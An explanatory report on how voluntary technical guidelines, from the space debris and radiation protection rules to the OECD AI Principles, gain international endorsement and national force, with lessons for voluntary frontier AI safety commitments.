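# How voluntary technical guidelines gain international endorsement and national force, and what this means for frontier AI safety commitments

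## What are voluntary technical guidelines, and what do endorsement and uptake add to them?

A voluntary technical guideline is a written recommendation on how to design, run or supervise a technology that creates no legal duty by itself. Such guidelines cover how long a dead satellite may stay in orbit, how much radiation a worker may receive and how much capital a bank should hold. Specialists usually write them. Some gain force later, when governments approve the text in an international body and national authorities write it into laws or licences. Others stall before that point, or are adopted in a weaker form than the specialists intended.

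Technical standards are a similar kind of guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body that unites national standards organisations, calls a standard "a formula that describes the best way of doing something" (quoted in Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). According to Fort, most such standards are voluntary but can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. The wording of the standard stays the same when this happens. The duty to follow it comes from the regulation and applies only to the people and firms under that regulator's authority.

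International lawyers use the term soft law for non-binding international texts that are meant to guide conduct. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) place it on a continuum between treaties and purely political positions. Their definition covers non-binding rules that affect how states read binding law, as well as promises that create expectations about future behaviour. The legal scholar Prosper Weil objected in 1983 that such obligations are "simply not law at all". Guzman and Meyer concede that, strictly speaking, he was right, but they are interested in these texts because states often act on them anyway. For example, President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty in 1979, and in 1982 the Reagan administration told the Soviet Union that it would not seek ratification. Both countries still applied the treaty's rules for several years, each on condition that the other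 did.

### The path from draft to national rule

A voluntary technical guideline usually goes through four stages. The first is drafting, in which an expert body settles the text on technical grounds. The second is endorsement, in which an intergovernmental body formally approves the guideline without making it binding. The third is national uptake, in which a country adopts the guideline in its laws, licence conditions, standards or administrative practice. The last is assessment, in which somebody compares what actors do with what the guideline recommends. A common form of assessment is peer review, in which experts from other member countries examine how one member has implemented the guideline.

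Endorsement mainly widens a guideline's audience. A text that a few agencies agreed on becomes a recommendation to every member of the endorsing body, including states that had no expert involved in drafting it. The guideline becomes legally binding only through uptake, which happens one country at a time, so it can be compulsory for a satellite operator in one state and optional for a competitor in another.

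The order of the stages varies, and national agreement or practice sometimes comes first. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) describes how technical consensus on space matters reaches the United Nations. Each spacefaring nation first reaches agreement among its own agencies, and then the nations hold talks with each other. Next, the topic goes onto the agenda of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which works by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. The UN General Assembly comes last. For orbital debris, the US Department of Defense already had a policy in 1987, six years before space agencies formed the committee that would write the first international debris guidelines.

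Guidelines also don't always go through every stage. A regulator may cite an ISO standard that no intergovernmental body has ever endorsed, and an endorsed guideline may wait for years without any country taking it up. Expert bodies also revise their texts after assessment. ISO typically does so every five years, which Fort considers a problem in a field that moves as fast as artificial intelligence.

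### Who writes the guidelines

Who drafts a guideline affects how much work remains after the draft is finished. Some drafters are associations of government agencies, such as the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), which produced the debris guidelines and whose members are national space agencies. Members that launch and operate spacecraft can apply a guideline to their own missions as soon as they agree on it, but they still need a regulator to reach private operators.

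A committee of regulators is better placed than an independent scientific commission to have its standards applied. The members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision oversee banks in their own countries, so the people who negotiate a capital standard work for the authorities that will later apply it. Guzman and Meyer count the Basel capital accord among the familiar examples of soft law. An independent scientific commission, such as the International Commission on Radiological Protection, has no such means of putting its recommendations into effect. It can recommend a dose limit, but its influence depends on whether governments and international agencies find its reasoning sound enough to adopt the limit.

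ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, do not fit neatly with any of these. They are private institutions in which national delegations hold equal votes, and industry leads much of the work. Fort notes that they do not set their own agenda, because members propose the work, and that they charge for most of their standards because sales fund the organisations.

Companies also write pledges for themselves, which they can word and later change without any outsider's consent. Much of the current regime for frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, consists of such pledges. These developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the risks they measure, the thresholds they set and what they do when a model reaches one. A number of them also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul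 in May 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers find international efforts on AI insufficient, partly because so many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

### What the verbs in a resolution signal

When an intergovernmental body responds to an expert text, diplomats bargain over which verb to use. The UN General Assembly, for example, may adopt a guideline, endorse it, welcome it or take note of it. In ordinary usage, a body that "adopts" a text makes it its own, while one that "endorses" a text approves something that usually remains somebody else's work. A body that "welcomes" a text can express pleasure that it exists without approving each of its recommendations. These distinctions are only conventions of language. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook for delegates published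 by UNITAR, the UN's training institute, lists "adopt", "endorse" and "welcome" among frequently used terms but defines none of them.

"Takes note of" is the exception, because delegates argued over its meaning. In March 2001 the Assembly's budget committee asked the UN Legal Counsel whether taking note of a report could mean agreeing with its contents. The Legal Counsel answered that taking note of a report without further comment authorised any specific action it proposed that needed the Assembly's decision and fitted within existing resources. Otherwise, taking note merely acknowledged that the report had been presented. States wanted a simpler rule, and the UN General Assembly's *Meaning of terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), a decision of 7 September that year, restated that both terms are neutral and express neither approval nor disapproval.

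None of these verbs creates a legal duty for states, because the UN Charter generally gives the Assembly power only to make recommendations. A 1986 UN legal opinion, reprinted by UNITAR, explains that resolutions are generally not binding even on the states that vote for them. The exceptions concern the running of the UN itself, such as its budget and each member's share of the costs, where a valid decision binds all members, including those that voted against it. A resolution on technical guidelines does not become one of these exceptions by using a stronger verb.

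The verb in a resolution still has consequences. Every resolution is a mandate for the UN Secretariat, so the wording can determine what UN staff work on. Regulators and campaigners can also cite the wording, and "the General Assembly endorsed this" is a better argument in a national ministry than "the General Assembly took note of it". Delegations therefore take the wording seriously, and the UN's editors ask to be told when even a punctuation mark has become politically sensitive.

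### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is agreement between what an actor does and what the guideline recommends, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is how far the guideline reduces the harm it addresses. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, illustrates the difference with speed limits. Most freeway drivers exceed the limit, so compliance is poor, yet the limit appears to slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months. Most residents drove much as before, and most of the very fast drivers came from other states. The old limit had restrained a small group of drivers, even though hardly anyone obeyed it strictly.

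Raustiala measures effectiveness by desired changes in behaviour, because many other causes affect the underlying problem. For a speed limit, that means measuring whether drivers slow down. A fall in deaths would be a fuller test, but it would be harder to attribute to the limit.

Actors also often comply with rules that have not changed their behavior. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties without their governments doing anything, because their factories had stopped polluting. The choice of baseline can also produce compliance without effect. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels and so credited Russia with huge reductions that had already happened. A compliance rate therefore reveals little about a rule's effect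 unless we know what the actors would have done without the rule.

### Why states choose texts that do not bind them

Guzman and Meyer find the popularity of soft law puzzling at first sight. They write that it would be surprising if General Motors negotiated a contract with its main suppliers and then declared it unenforceable. States do the equivalent all the time, even on matters very important to them.

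Governments use non-binding texts partly because they are faster. Treaty negotiations routinely take years (the Uruguay Round of trade talks took eight), and some of that time is spent arguing over wording that matters only because it will be binding. A non-binding text can take effect as soon as the parties agree on it.

A voluntary guideline is also easier to change, which matters a great deal when the technology is still developing. Guzman and Meyer argue that when states are unsure whether a rule will suit future conditions, they may prefer a text that is easy to depart from. A state that finds the rule outdated can then act differently and draw others after it, without a formal renegotiation. But a state that merely wants to avoid its commitments can depart just as easily.

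Joining a soft law agreement is also less risky than joining a treaty. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation or suffers retaliation, but the injured state does not gain what the offender loses, whereas a company that breaks a contract and pays damages gives the money to the injured party. Retaliating may even harm the injured state. If some breaches are likely whether or not the text is binding, the parties as a group may therefore lose less under soft law. This also makes it easier for a hesitant government to sign.

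Non-binding texts also avoid ratification, the domestic approval that many treaties require, but Guzman and Meyer think this commonly cited advantage is overstated. In British-style parliamentary systems the government normally controls the legislature, authoritarian governments face no real check, and a US president can conclude some binding agreements without Congress's approval. Avoiding the Senate's two-thirds vote is convenient for the US government, but it cannot explain why governments everywhere use soft law.

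Raustiala argues that non-binding agreements can be more ambitious than treaties. Governments that care about their record of compliance resist binding standards they might fail to meet, so treaties tend to settle at a level everyone can reach. Without a legal obligation, governments are somewhat less cautious. States around the North Sea made both binding and non-binding agreements on marine pollution, and the non-binding ones were far more ambitious.

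The standard objection to demanding voluntary guidelines is that a government can take credit for endorsing one and then ignore it, and no court will hear a complaint. Defenders of soft law accept much of this. Guzman and Meyer agree that a soft commitment is less credible than a treaty and that, all else equal, it changes behaviour less. But they argue that all else is seldom equal, because a state that agrees to drop the binding form can ask for stricter content in return.

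Treaties are not an especially demanding standard of comparison either, since most contain no sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their regulatory agreements, but warn that people draw distorted lessons from this because states choose the obligations they will later be judged on. The same warning applies to guidelines, because a committee that works by consensus can write down what its members already do and then report high compliance.

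How much the objection matters depends largely on whether anyone monitors compliance. Raustiala recounts a study by the political scientist Marc Levy of Europe's acid rain regime, which began with a convention in 1979. Its rules were legally binding but weak, and Levy found that they worked mainly as a public register of which countries had accepted which standard. Campaigners in Britain used the targets to embarrass their government, and could cite any failure to meet one. This required clear benchmarks, credible data on emissions and a government that had to respond to criticism at home.

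## How did the space debris guidelines get from space agencies to the UN General Assembly?

The guidelines on space debris went through every stage from drafting to assessment, and public documents give dates for almost every step. Space debris consists of man-made objects in Earth orbit, or re-entering the atmosphere, that no longer function. It includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages and many fragments. In *Recent Developments in Space Debris Mitigation Policy and Practices*, Nicholas Johnson, NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris, attributed 37 per cent of all catalogued objects in orbit at the start of 2006 to break-ups of spacecraft and rocket bodies. The usual cause was a faulty propulsion system, and few of the fragments came from deliberate destruction. Most of the propulsion explosions happened after the mission had ended, when fuel or pressurised gas remained on board.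 Operators can prevent them by emptying the tanks and discharging the batteries, which engineers call passivation.

### The collision problem and the first national policies

Collisions were the longer-term worry. In the late 1970s the NASA scientist Donald Kessler proposed that colliding objects could crowd low Earth orbit, the region below 2,000 km, until nobody could use it. The National Academies trace official concern back to the anti-satellite tests of the 1960s and their implications for national security. The Department of Defense and NASA therefore had the most at stake within the US government.

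Steptoe (2001), in *Legal Standards for Orbital Debris Mitigation*, could still cite only one known accidental collision between man-made objects in space. In July 1996, a fragment of an Ariane rocket stage launched ten years earlier hit the French military satellite Cerise. Observers also blamed debris for damage to the cockpit windows on dozens of Space Shuttle flights.

The first American debris rules were narrow. In 1981, NASA began requiring the removal of leftover propellant from the second stages of Delta rockets at the end of a mission. Debris first appeared in national space policy in February 1988, when the Reagan administration declared that "all space sectors will seek to minimize the creation of space debris", but this statement gave engineers no specific limit to design to.

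NASA's Safety Standard 1740.14, issued in August 1995, required programmes to plan to empty their energy sources after the mission, and either to limit a spacecraft's remaining time in orbit to 25 years or to move it to a disposal orbit. Programmes also had to submit two debris assessments, one at the preliminary design review and the other 45 days before the critical design review. The 25-year rule goes back at least to this standard. *Orbital Debris Mitigation*, a NASA web page, describes the 1995 guidelines as the first comprehensive set from any space agency. In 1997, the US government used them to develop practices for all its agencies, which it formally adopted in February 2001 after several years of coordinating with industry.

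### The agencies write a common text

Debris from any country's launches can hit a satellite, so American rules alone could not protect American spacecraft. Talks between the space agencies of the United States, Russia, Japan and Europe led to the founding of the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) in 1993. Its members exchange research, cooperate on projects and identify ways to limit debris. By 2002 it had eleven members: the European Space Agency and representatives of Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States.

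The committee is still fairly small, with 13 members, three associate members and about 130 delegates, according to a UK Space Agency representative in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Scientific and Technical Subcommittee*, an automatic transcript of a 2026 meeting. The delegates work in four groups, on measurements, modelling of the debris environment, protection of spacecraft and mitigation. Companies do not take part directly. The representative said this was to ensure impartiality, although member states draw on their national industries when they set research priorities.

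The mitigation group took on the task of developing the guidelines at the IADC's 17th meeting, in Darmstadt on 11–13 October 1999. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Space Debris Mitigation Standards* lists the task as Action Item 17.2. The group worked on a draft with the IADC's Steering Group during 2001 and 2002. The Steering Group adopted the guidelines by consensus in October 2002, during the World Space Congress in Houston.

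The United Nations' *Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee space debris mitigation guidelines* (2002), which brought the guidelines to COPUOS, includes a foreword that lists eleven sources. Among them are NASA's 1995 standard, a Japanese standard from March 1996, a French one from April 1999 and a Russian one from 2000. The IADC presented its guidelines as a description of existing practices. It reported that its own study, some other studies and "a number of existing national guidelines" had found the 25-year limit to be "reasonable and appropriate".

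This probably helps explain how eleven members reached consensus in three years, since several were agreeing to something close to their own rules. So the warning by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom about high compliance rates applies here. But the IADC also studied how a limit on time in orbit would affect collision rates and the growth of the debris population, and its guidelines extended the 25-year figure to agencies that had no such rule.

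### Why the technical work came before the legal debate

The United Nations took up space debris long before the IADC had written its guidelines. COPUOS has two subcommittees, one scientific and technical and the other legal. Debris went on the agenda of the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee in February 1994, in accordance with a General Assembly resolution of December 1993, according to the UN technical report on debris. For the next five years the Subcommittee concentrated on research into measurement, mathematical modelling and spacecraft protection, according to the preface to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* (2010). This work ended in the technical report of 1999. The Subcommittee meant the report to give delegations a common understanding of debris before they discussed what to do about it.

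In February 2001 eight states, including the United States, Russia and China, proposed the next phase. All except Canada had an agency on the IADC's 2002 membership list. Under the United Nations' *Proposal of a work plan for the item entitled “Space debris”* (2001), the IADC would present its proposals in 2003, the Subcommittee might endorse their use in 2004, and states would begin voluntary annual reports on national implementation in 2005. The eight states called this timetable notional because it depended on how long other governments would need. The plan gave the Legal Subcommittee no role.

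NASA lawyers had argued for this order. In a 2000 paper, Edward Frankle, the agency's general counsel, wrote that the Legal Subcommittee could not realistically turn technical standards into international principles until states had widely adopted them and gained experience with them. He doubted that a long debate over legal standards would make spacefaring countries act any sooner. His colleague Steptoe repeated and expanded the argument a year later.

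States knew little about what particular measures cost or how well they worked, so Steptoe wanted guidelines that experts could adjust as experience grew. He also thought that debris rules would give COPUOS a new role. Its earlier work on liability, the rescue of astronauts and remote sensing had mostly concerned the rights and obligations of states affected by other states' space activities, whereas debris rules would involve an international body in spacecraft design. Steptoe thought COPUOS was better suited to judging technical standards from a policy or legal perspective, as it was not a standards-setting organisation.

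Commercial operators feared that they would pay for debris measures while rivals in other countries did not. This complicated Steptoe's case because it looks like an argument for binding rules. He accepted much of this, writing that states needed assurance that others would comply, and he considered debris a poor subject for the kind of voluntary principles that COPUOS had produced before. He proposed that states commit themselves outside COPUOS, either by writing the IADC guidelines into agreements on joint missions or by issuing parallel declarations that they would apply them. States make such declarations under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement on missile exports. Either route could make the guidelines more compulsory than a set of UN principles.

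The proposed order also suited the United States. By Steptoe's own account, American standards were the foundation of the IADC's work, so starting with the technical experts meant starting from American practice. Countries outside the IADC had no say until the text reached COPUOS.

### The Subcommittee writes its own version

The IADC presented its guidelines to the Subcommittee in February 2003, as planned. The United States had wanted the Subcommittee to endorse the IADC text itself, but delegations decided to write a separate UN document based on it.

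Few governments seem to have objected in writing. The United Nations' *Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee proposals on space debris mitigation* (2003), a four-page note from that December, includes replies from India, Italy and Turkey. In 2004 the Subcommittee set up a Working Group on Space Debris to consider the comments, and the group invited interested states to help update the IADC's proposals. (Johnson dates the group to 2005, when drafting began, but the United Nations report on the 2004 session includes a report from the group as an annex.) In 2005 the Subcommittee adopted a new work plan that called for its own guidelines by 2007, as SpaceRef's *Annual United Nations Meeting on Space Debris* (2005) reported.

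Johnson writes that the IADC guidelines were "well received" but does not explain why delegations wanted another text. The eventual UN guidelines explain briefly that COPUOS saw a benefit in "high-level qualitative guidelines" that would have wider acceptance in the global space community. In practice, COPUOS gave up detail to gain the agreement of states that had not negotiated the IADC guidelines.

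The Working Group prepared a preliminary draft in June 2005 and revised it in Vienna in February 2006. The group approved a consensus text on 28 February, according to the United Nations' *Progress report of the Working Group on Space Debris* (2006). Governments then had a year to examine the text at home before the Subcommittee decided on it.

The United Nations report on the February 2007 session records four conditions for the new text. It would use the IADC guidelines as its technical basis, remain consistent with their goals and substance, be no more stringent than they were, and stay voluntary. The limit on stringency meant that states that joined the discussion late could soften the IADC's recommendations but not tighten them.

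After a year of review, governments changed the substance of only one sentence. The 2006 draft allowed justified exceptions but gave no examples. The final text cites the UN treaties and principles on outer space as an example of what may justify one. One delegation complained that this weakened the guidelines but said it would not oppose consensus, and the Subcommittee adopted them at the same meeting.

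### Endorsement by COPUOS and the General Assembly

COPUOS endorsed the guidelines in June 2007, but the UN report on that session shows that delegations still disagreed about what they should lead to. Some said that non-binding guidelines were insufficient and would disadvantage developing countries, and they wanted the Legal Subcommittee to consider debris with a view to binding rules. Frankle and Steptoe had hoped to postpone this debate. Other delegations worried about long-lived debris from the intentional destruction of satellites, and others thought that weapons in space might be a greater danger than debris. The report does not name the speakers, so it does not show how many states held each view.

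Some delegations also wanted a separate UN General Assembly resolution on the guidelines, to stress their importance. The Assembly instead endorsed them in resolution 62/217, a general resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space. The German edition, *Internationale Zusammenarbeit bei der friedlichen Nutzung des Weltraums* (2007), records that the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 22 December 2007.

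The Assembly endorsed the guidelines, agreed that they reflected the existing practices of national and international organisations, and invited member states to implement them through national mechanisms. The invitation went to every UN member, whereas the IADC had represented eleven agencies.

### What the UN text kept and what it left out

The two documents cover much the same ground, and the UN version is shorter and less precise.

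| Subject | IADC guidelines, 2002 | UN guidelines, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Disposal from low Earth orbit | De-orbit, preferably by direct re-entry, or move to an orbit with a shorter lifetime; 25 years is a reasonable limit | Remove in a controlled way or, if that is impossible, choose an orbit that avoids a long-term presence; no number |
| Passivation | Empty or make safe all stored energy, with separate advice for each type of component | The same basic recommendation, with a short explanation |
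| Intentional destruction | Do not plan or conduct destruction that will create long-lived debris | Avoid such destruction; carry out "necessary" break-ups at low altitude |
| Disposal from geostationary orbit | Raise the orbit by a minimum distance, with a formula | Choose an orbit that avoids long-term interference; no formula |
| Project planning | Write a debris plan for each project, with a compliance table | No equivalent |
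| Main addressee | Organisations that plan and operate missions | Member states and international organisations |

The UN text dropped the 25-year figure. Guideline 6 recommends avoiding a "long-term presence" in low Earth orbit, but the document does not define "long-term". A satellite that stays there for 60 years after its mission exceeds the IADC's limit, but its operator could argue that 60 years is acceptable under the UN wording.

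Readers could still find the 25-year limit through the UN guidelines, which name the 2002 IADC text as their reference version and refer readers to the latest version for more detail. The IADC (2007) kept the limit in its first revision, in September of that year. In 2020, the agencies added success rates for disposal (IADC, 2021). By 2026, after four revisions, they recommended the shortest practical time in orbit and never more than 25 years. The Subcommittee had noted in 2007 that it could amend its own guidelines to follow such revisions.

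A similar loss of precision affected geostationary orbit, the ring about 35,786 km above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. The IADC recommended that operators raise a satellite at the end of its mission by at least

235 km + (1,000 × C_R × A/m)

where C_R measures how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite and A/m is its area in square metres divided by its dry mass in kilograms. The 235 km consists of a 200 km protected zone and 35 km for the pull of the Sun, the Moon and the Earth's uneven gravity. For a satellite with a C_R of 1.5 and an area-to-mass ratio of 0.02, the formula gives 265 km. An inspector could check an operator's manoeuvre against that number, but the UN guideline gives no distance to check.

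The recommendation on passivation changed little between the two texts. Both recommend that operators deplete or make safe all stored energy once they no longer need it. The UN version omits engineering advice, such as the warning that designing a pressure vessel to leak before it bursts does not by itself make it safe enough. Governments had little reason to resist the basic recommendation. Johnson described passivation in 2006 as routine for virtually all of the world's launch vehicles, and the UN guidelines call it the most effective measure against break-ups.

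The UN guidelines are weaker than the IADC's on intentional destruction, although the IADC's also left some room for it. One IADC clause rules out planning or conducting any destruction that will generate long-lived debris. A later IADC clause only advises against intentional destruction, and adds that operators should carry out break-ups low enough for the fragments to fall back soon. The UN guidelines use the milder "should be avoided" and introduce the idea of a necessary break-up. They do not define necessity, so a government that wants to destroy a satellite can decide for itself whether the exception applies.

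The UN text describes the problem more firmly than the IADC's. The IADC wrote in 2002 that debris posed "little risk to ordinary unmanned spacecraft" at the time, and justified action on the grounds that the debris population was growing. The UN guidelines state that the current debris environment poses a risk to spacecraft. Both texts present their view as the common understanding since the same 1999 report. Governments were evidently more willing to strengthen the description of the problem than to accept a specific number of years.

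The UN text was more useful to governments in one respect because it was addressed to states rather than organisations. The IADC had encouraged organisations to consult its guidelines when setting standards for their missions. The UN version recommends that states act through "national mechanisms", which gives a regulator a reason to apply the guidelines to private operators.

### The National Academies' five steps

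The National Academies treat the debris guidelines as a model for other international work in space. The guidelines went through five steps: domestic consensus, talks between spacefaring nations, a place on the COPUOS agenda, agreement there on a text, and adoption by the General Assembly. The main dates fit this order, from the first US policies in the late 1980s to the Assembly's resolution in December 2007.

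The early steps overlapped considerably, though. When debris reached the UN agenda in 1994, NASA's detailed standard was more than a year away, and the Japanese, French and Russian standards came later, so national consensus had hardly begun to form in most of these countries. The National Academies attribute the agenda item ultimately to the IADC's work, but the IADC was then only about a year old. It seems more likely that the same governments were pursuing the subject in the IADC and the UN at the same time.

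Their account also skips from the 1999 technical report to the UN guidelines of 2007, leaving out the IADC's own guidelines, the plan to endorse them unchanged, and the rewriting that removed the 25-year figure. The IADC took three years to write its text, and the UN bodies then took almost five more to turn it into one that the General Assembly could endorse.

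## How long does endorsement take, and what holds it up?

The General Assembly endorsed the debris guidelines a little over eight years after the IADC decided to write them. That pace is not unusual. Governments endorsed a set of principles on artificial intelligence within nine months of the experts' first meeting, while a second set of space guidelines took almost ten years. In radiation protection, each new set of scientific recommendations takes about a decade to become national law in Europe.

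### Radiation protection

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), founded in 1928, revises its general recommendations roughly every fifteen years. The current set, Publication 103, replaced the 1990 recommendations. The ICRP released a first draft for public comment in June 2004 and a second in 2006, and approved the final text in March 2007.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revises its Basic Safety Standards on radiation after the ICRP changes its advice. Its Board of Governors approved the new version in September 2011, four and a half years after the ICRP had finished revising its advice. The agency published it that November as an interim edition, because several co-sponsors of the standards, including the World Health Organization, had yet to approve it. The final edition came out in July 2014. The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and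 bind states in projects that the agency assists. Otherwise, governments decide whether to apply them.

In the European Union the recommendations become compulsory. The Euratom Treaty, which covers nuclear matters, requires basic standards for protecting workers and the public. The EU's ministers can adopt these standards by qualified majority, so a single government cannot block them. The ministers adopted Directive 2013/59/Euratom on 5 December 2013 and gave member states until 6 February 2018 to write it into national law, almost eleven years after the ICRP approved its recommendations. The previous round took nine and a half years, from the ICRP's recommendations of November 1990 to the European deadline of May 2000.

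The binding European directive kept the ICRP's main numbers. The ICRP recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year on average over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted by the harm it is likely to do.) The directive sets the limit at 20 millisieverts in any single year, though authorities may allow up to 50 in special circumstances if the five-year average stays within 20. This makes the directive slightly stricter than the ICRP's recommendation, whereas COPUOS removed the 25-year figure from the debris guidelines before endorsing them.

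Much of the delay comes from waiting for the next scheduled revision. In April 2011 the ICRP cut its recommended annual dose limit for the lens of the eye from 150 millisieverts to an average of 20, after evidence that cataracts form at lower doses than scientists had thought. The IAEA had almost finished revising its safety standards by then, but it added the new limit before its Board approved them five months later.

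National practice varied despite the European deadline. Britain's new regulations took effect on 1 January 2018, a month early. Germany passed a new Radiation Protection Act in 2017, but most of it took effect only on 31 December 2018, almost eleven months late. The United States has no treaty obligation of this kind. In 2016 its Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped work on aligning its rules with Publication 103, and it kept an annual limit of 50 millisieverts for workers, although the ICRP had recommended a lower average since 1990.

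### The OECD AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies, produced the first intergovernmental principles on AI. It brought together more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD Council adopted the principles as a formal but non-binding recommendation on 22 May 2019, with the support of all 36 members and six other countries.

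A month later, trade and digital economy ministers from the G20, a forum of major economies, agreed on "G20 AI Principles" taken from the OECD text. G20 leaders welcomed them in Osaka at the end of June. This brought in China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had joined the OECD recommendation in May.

The OECD Council, like COPUOS, normally needs the agreement of all its members. But OECD members had fairly similar economies and legal systems, and few had AI laws that the principles could contradict. The text was also easy to comply with. Its five principles on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and its five recommendations on government policy, contain no thresholds or deadlines. For example, the principle that AI systems should be robust and secure doesn't specify how robust a particular system has to be.

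The G20 step was quick because Russia and China did not have to negotiate the OECD text from the beginning and could accept general principles without changing anything at home. The principles reached governments outside the OECD within weeks, which is evidence that a small group can sometimes draft for a much larger one. This is weaker evidence about technical guidelines with numerical limits, since the IADC tried the same thing in 2003 and COPUOS decided to rewrite its text.

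### The guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space

COPUOS itself tried something more ambitious than the debris guidelines. In 2010 its Scientific and Technical Subcommittee set up a working group on the long-term sustainability of outer space activities. The group was asked to identify areas of concern, propose measures and produce voluntary guidelines, according to *Adoption and background of the Guidelines*, a web page of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). The subject had become urgent after two events. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, leaving thousands of pieces of debris, and in 2009 a defunct Russian military satellite collided with an Iridium communications satellite (Aerospace America, 2018).

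This time, government delegations wrote the guidelines in the COPUOS working group. Experts contributed, but no outside expert body supplied a finished text, so the delegations settled technical and political questions together.

Some emerging space states resisted from the start. Martinez (2023), in *Implementing the Long-Term Sustainability Guidelines*, reports that some saw the project as an attempt by the leading space nations to make it harder for others to enter, while others thought debris was a problem only for developed space nations. Martinez chaired the working group and later ran the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, so he knows the negotiations well but has a stake in their reputation. By his account, sustainability did not become the dominant subject in COPUOS until about 2013.

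COPUOS agreed on a first set of 12 guidelines in June 2016 but did not send them to the General Assembly. In February 2018 the Subcommittee reached consensus on nine more guidelines and a preamble. The 21 guidelines cover national regulation, safe operations, international cooperation and research. They include checking for possible collisions throughout controlled flight and taking precautions when laser beams pass through space. David Kendall, then chair of COPUOS, told Aerospace America that delegations had negotiated "every word, every dot, every comma".

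The full committee was due to adopt the guidelines in June 2018 but did not. A year later, SpaceNews cited unnamed sources familiar with the process who said Russia had wanted to add seven more. The drafts that remained without agreement included ones on the active removal of objects from orbit and on unauthorised access to the software of foreign satellites. Such proposals affect military interests much more directly than a request to share contact details.

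The public record shows two groups of states with different plans for what should come next, but not which governments opposed each of these drafts. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2019), Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States proposed a new working group on implementing the agreed guidelines. Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Pakistan and Russia submitted their own proposal on how such a group should work. South Africa chaired informal talks during the session to find a compromise.

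The committee adopted the 21 guidelines in June 2019 and left the remaining drafts to a new working group. The group's mandate was a compromise. It would consider possible new guidelines and could draw on the unfinished drafts, so the Russian proposals could still be discussed. It would also share experience of implementation, as the Western side had proposed, and help emerging space nations build expertise.

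In resolution 74/82 that December, the General Assembly "welcomed with appreciation" the committee's adoption of the guidelines, but did not itself approve each one. SpaceNews had reported in June that the guidelines were going to the Assembly for endorsement, and "endorse" was the verb the Assembly had used for the debris guidelines in 2007.

The disputes continued in the new working group. COPUOS had expected it to agree on a five-year plan in 2020, but the plan it eventually followed ran from 2022 to 2026. In June 2026 the group could not agree on all aspects of its next plan and postponed the matter to February 2027.

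### The timelines compared

The table gives the months between stages, counted from calendar month to calendar month. For radiation protection the count starts with the first public draft, because the ICRP had been discussing changes informally for years. In the other cases it starts when the drafting group received its task or first met.

| Guideline | Drafting | From draft to first intergovernmental approval | Later steps | Total |
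|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space debris | Oct 1999 to Oct 2002: 36 months | COPUOS, June 2007: 56 months | General Assembly, Dec 2007: 6 months | 98 months |
| Radiation protection (Publication 103) | June 2004 to March 2007: 33 months | IAEA Board, Sept 2011: 54 months | Euratom directive, Dec 2013: 27 months; deadline for national law, Feb 2018: 50 months | 87 months to the IAEA's approval, 164 to the deadline |
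| OECD AI Principles | Sept 2018 to Feb 2019: 5 months | OECD Council, May 2019: 3 months | G20, June 2019: 1 month | 9 months |
| Long-term sustainability of space | Feb 2010 to Feb 2018: 96 months | COPUOS, June 2019: 16 months | General Assembly, Dec 2019: 6 months | 118 months |

Governments did most of their bargaining over the sustainability guidelines while drafting them, so it is fairer to compare the total time for drafting and approval. The sustainability guidelines took COPUOS 112 months, and the debris guidelines took 92, including the IADC's three years. Starting from the space agencies' text may have saved some time on the debris guidelines, but the sustainability guidelines also contained three times as many recommendations, so the comparison does not prove that a separate expert body makes the process faster.

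The last step took six months in both space cases because COPUOS meets in June and the General Assembly votes on its work in December. Missing a session causes a longer delay, since COPUOS holds only one full session a year. Russia's demand in 2018 therefore delayed the sustainability guidelines by a year, even though delegations already had an agreed text.

### What consensus lets a single state do

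Under the consensus rule, a government can block a text it does not object to in order to get something else. Russia had joined the consensus on the 21 guidelines in February 2018, but in June it wanted more guidelines. Negotiating the guidelines as a package probably made the final agreement possible, since every delegation could get something it wanted. But it also delayed the easier guidelines until the harder ones were settled, so the twelve from 2016 had to wait for the other nine.

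Consensus does not always have this effect. In 2007 one delegation complained that a late change had weakened the debris guidelines but still let them pass. The OECD needed agreement from all its members and got it within three months of the experts' last meeting. The effect seems to depend on whether any member wants a different result badly enough to accept the blame for blocking. Technical guidelines on space are especially vulnerable to blocking because the states with the most expertise are also military rivals.

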